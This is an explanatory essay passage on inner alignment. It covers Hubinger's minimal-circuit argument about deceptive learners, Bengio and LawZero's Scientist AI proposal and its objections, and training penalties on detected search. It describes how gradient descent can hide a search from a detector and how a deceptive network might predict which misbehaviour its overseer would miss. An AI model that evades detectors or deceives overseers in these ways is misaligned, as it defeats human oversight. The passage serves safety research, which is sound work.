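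The counterexample works because the pressure to be small applies to the learner and not to the policies it finds. For instance, a compact search might favour policies with short descriptions, which could include planners with bad objectives. Checking the learner's objective would reveal nothing wrong, because the learner looks for policies that do well on the data, as intended. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes the general difficulty as passing on a safety guarantee from the training process to whatever search the trained model runs. Hubinger left open whether some other measure could lead the learner to search only for minimal circuits in turn.

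Step 2 drew the main objection. A commenter asked why the smallest circuit would learn each policy instead of already containing it, since people learn when they don't know the answer. Hubinger replied that the number of gates needed to store policies grows with the number of tasks, while one learner can serve them all. If the learner needs 10 billion gates and each stored policy needs a million, the learner takes fewer gates once there are more than 10,000 tasks. The commenter accepted that a plain table would eventually need more gates than a learner, but still expected good heuristics to solve the tasks without learning.

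Another commenter noticed that the proof would still work if deception were replaced with any other property, and that it never uses the assumption that the circuit searches. Steps 4 and 5 only combine many tasks into one. The conclusion therefore depends on whether a minimal circuit for some set of tasks is deceptive. Steps 2 and 3 describe how one could be, but don't prove it. The description is plausible because language models already pick up new tasks from examples in their prompts.

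No one has proved that preferring small circuits is a reliable safeguard. It might reduce wasteful scheming if the fastest way to do a task involves no learning. Developers also can't find minimal circuits for realistic tasks, so they would have to penalize size or computing time during training. A penalty strong enough to matter would probably also remove some of the model's useful skills.

### Scientist AI

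Instead of limiting how much a model can compute, developers can restrict what training rewards it for. Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that might explain the available data. An inference system then uses these theories to estimate how likely each possible answer to a question is. In general terms,

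P(answer | question, data) = Σ_theories P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data).

An operator might ask whether closing a dam's gates tonight will flood the valley. Suppose the data gives a 30% chance that the water gauge is blocked, and the probability of a flood is 80% if the gauge is blocked and 5% if it is working. The overall probability of a flood is then 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 5%, or 27.5%. A system that used only the more probable theory, that the gauge is working, would answer 5%, so keeping several theories makes a system less likely to overlook a danger.

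Scientist AI resembles Hubinger's pure world model, except that people ask an inference system questions instead of reading the network with inspection tools. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, explain the safety idea in terms of three pillars of agency: intelligence, affordances (ways to affect the world) and goal-directedness. Scientist AI is meant to have as much intelligence as possible but little of the other two. According to the 2025 proposal, removing one pillar is enough to eliminate agency, but the design constrains two in case one of the constraints fails.

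LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads this research, blames unwanted goals largely on how companies train assistants. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training a model to please people gives it a stake in the consequences of its answers, which leads to flattery and what the organization calls implicit agency. The predictor in Scientist AI is never trained to act or hold a conversation.

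The predictor also learns to treat "someone claimed X" and "X is true" as different statements. If the training data contains ten letters from a dam's owner insisting the dam is safe, a model that imitates text may learn to repeat the claim. The predictor should instead look for the best explanation of the letters, which might be that the dam is safe or that the owner wants to sell it. LawZero hopes this will let the predictor learn from human text without absorbing human goals.

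LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) announced a mathematical safety case for the design. Its main requirement is consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards a prediction for the consequences of making it. A chess predictor trained this way would gain nothing by exaggerating the chance of a queen trade to make later moves easier to predict. Separate, auditable code handles any information search or tool use in the wider system, and a guardrail withholds answers that it rates as too risky.

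The central claim is that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers. Such patterns are supposed to be rare among untrained networks, and training does not directly push networks towards them. Dishonest answers are also inaccurate, so training for accuracy should penalize coordinated deception.

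### Objections to Scientist AI

The strength of this argument depends on how rare coordinated dishonesty is. If a catastrophe required twenty false answers and each had an independent 1% chance of being false, the probability of all twenty would be 1 in 10^40. But the answers would not be independent if a single routine falsified all twenty, and Demski suspects that adding such a routine might take only a short piece of code. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, he rejects the view that networks trained only to predict are exempt from the problem, because researchers have no formal tools for telling when mesa-optimizers can arise. LawZero's result could help fill this gap if its conditions hold for networks that developers can train in practice.

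The predictor may also have to search. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that the predictor generates hypotheses and uses them to evaluate answers. This is close to comparing candidates against a standard, although the candidates are theories rather than actions. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that the 2025 proposal doesn't define the scope of the world model, which could include people's social and mental lives. The predictor would then have to forecast people who plan, and doing this well might require a planner. Scientist AI might therefore meet the narrow version of the no-optimizer condition, which forbids only search that selects outputs for their consequences, but it would probably fail the broad version.

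Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that agency could emerge despite the design, by accident or because someone deliberately modifies the system. Modification might not require retraining, since a short program could repeatedly query the predictor for the action that would best achieve some goal, then carry out that action. The safety case covers dangers that arise within the predictor, but doesn't prevent people from building an agent around it.

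One proposed use is as a guardrail that checks other AI systems' actions. If it blocked any action with more than a 1% risk of serious harm, it would reject an agent's request to close the dam's gates, for which the estimated risk is 27.5%. The guardrail would reduce the danger from agents but would not remove search from the agents themselves.

It is still unclear how much capability developers would give up by excluding search. A predictor that only estimates probabilities can't run a company or write and test a program until someone adds code to choose its questions and act on its answers. LawZero's argument is mathematical, so it doesn't show how well the predictor and added code together would perform compared with agents that developers train directly on results.

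### Penalizing detected search

If developers have a detector, they can use its output in training. The simplest version adds a penalty to the usual loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × p

Here p is the detector's estimate of the probability that the network contains a search, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A model might run a search only on inputs that nobody can construct. Relaxed adversarial training, the scheme in Hubinger's 2019 post, addresses this by using descriptions of inputs. An adversary might propose "a text that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. The overseer then estimates how likely such a text is to appear in use and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it does, and the penalty depends on the product of the two estimates. If a network contained a routine triggered by those factors, an overseer who understood the routine could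 penalize the network without triggering it. The method needs accurate estimates of both probabilities and very good inspection tools.

Whether a penalty on search is safe depends on Hubinger's buffer and oversight gradient conditions. The detector must respond while the search is still harmless, and the penalty must then move the network away from danger. But gradient descent can lower the detector's score either by removing the search or by changing it into a form the detector misses.

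A toy model shows how both can happen. Let s be the strength of a search and v the fraction of it that the detector detects. The search improves performance by s and incurs a penalty of 4sv, so the total loss is −s + 4sv. Gradient descent then changes s at a rate of 1 − 4v and v at a rate of −4s. Initially v is 1, because the detector detects the whole search.

If the search starts at a strength of 0.5, it disappears while v is still about 0.81. If it starts at a strength of 1, it weakens only to about 0.66. By then v has fallen to a quarter and the penalty no longer outweighs the benefit, so the search starts to grow again. When v reaches zero, the search's strength is about 0.71 and rising, but the detector no longer registers it. The penalty therefore eliminates searches that start below a strength of 0.75 but hides stronger ones.

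The model assumes that hiding a search has no downside and that training changes strength and visibility equally easily. In a real network, hiding might be harder, which would make the penalty more effective, or there might be many more ways to hide. Still, the example supports Hubinger's preference for acting early. It also shows that a detector can stop being useful even if the network isn't deceptive, because gradient descent makes whatever changes lower the loss. A deceptive network would add another danger, and Hubinger considers one that represents the overseer's standard and uses it to predict which misbehaviour the overseer would miss.

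An error rate measured before such training may therefore be far too low afterwards. In the earlier invented example, if training cut the detector's catch rate from 80% to 40%, the probability of search after a clean result would be 21%, but an overseer still using the old rate would estimate 8%.

Developers can avoid much of this problem by using the detector to stop training rather than steer it. If they discard every run that fails and start again with new random weights, the first network to pass still has an 8% chance of containing a search, however many runs they discard. This holds only if they don't adjust the training method to get more passes. The drawback is that every discarded run wastes the computing power that went into it.

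Retraining from an earlier version of the network takes less computation than starting from scratch. Hubinger suggests using a trusted earlier version of the model to find the point at which unacceptable behaviour first appeared, then retraining from just before it. If developers had saved the network after each of a million training steps, and the search persisted once it appeared, they could find where it began in about 20 inspections, because each inspection halves the range. They would still need to change the training method in some way, or the search might return.

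A training penalty on detected search guarantees the absence of search only if the detector still works on networks trained to avoid triggering it. Developers can test this by checking the trained network with a second detector that was not used in training, but both detectors may miss the same kinds of search. How much capability is lost depends on what the penalty removes, and a broad detector would penalize harmless and useful kinds of search, as a broad ban would.
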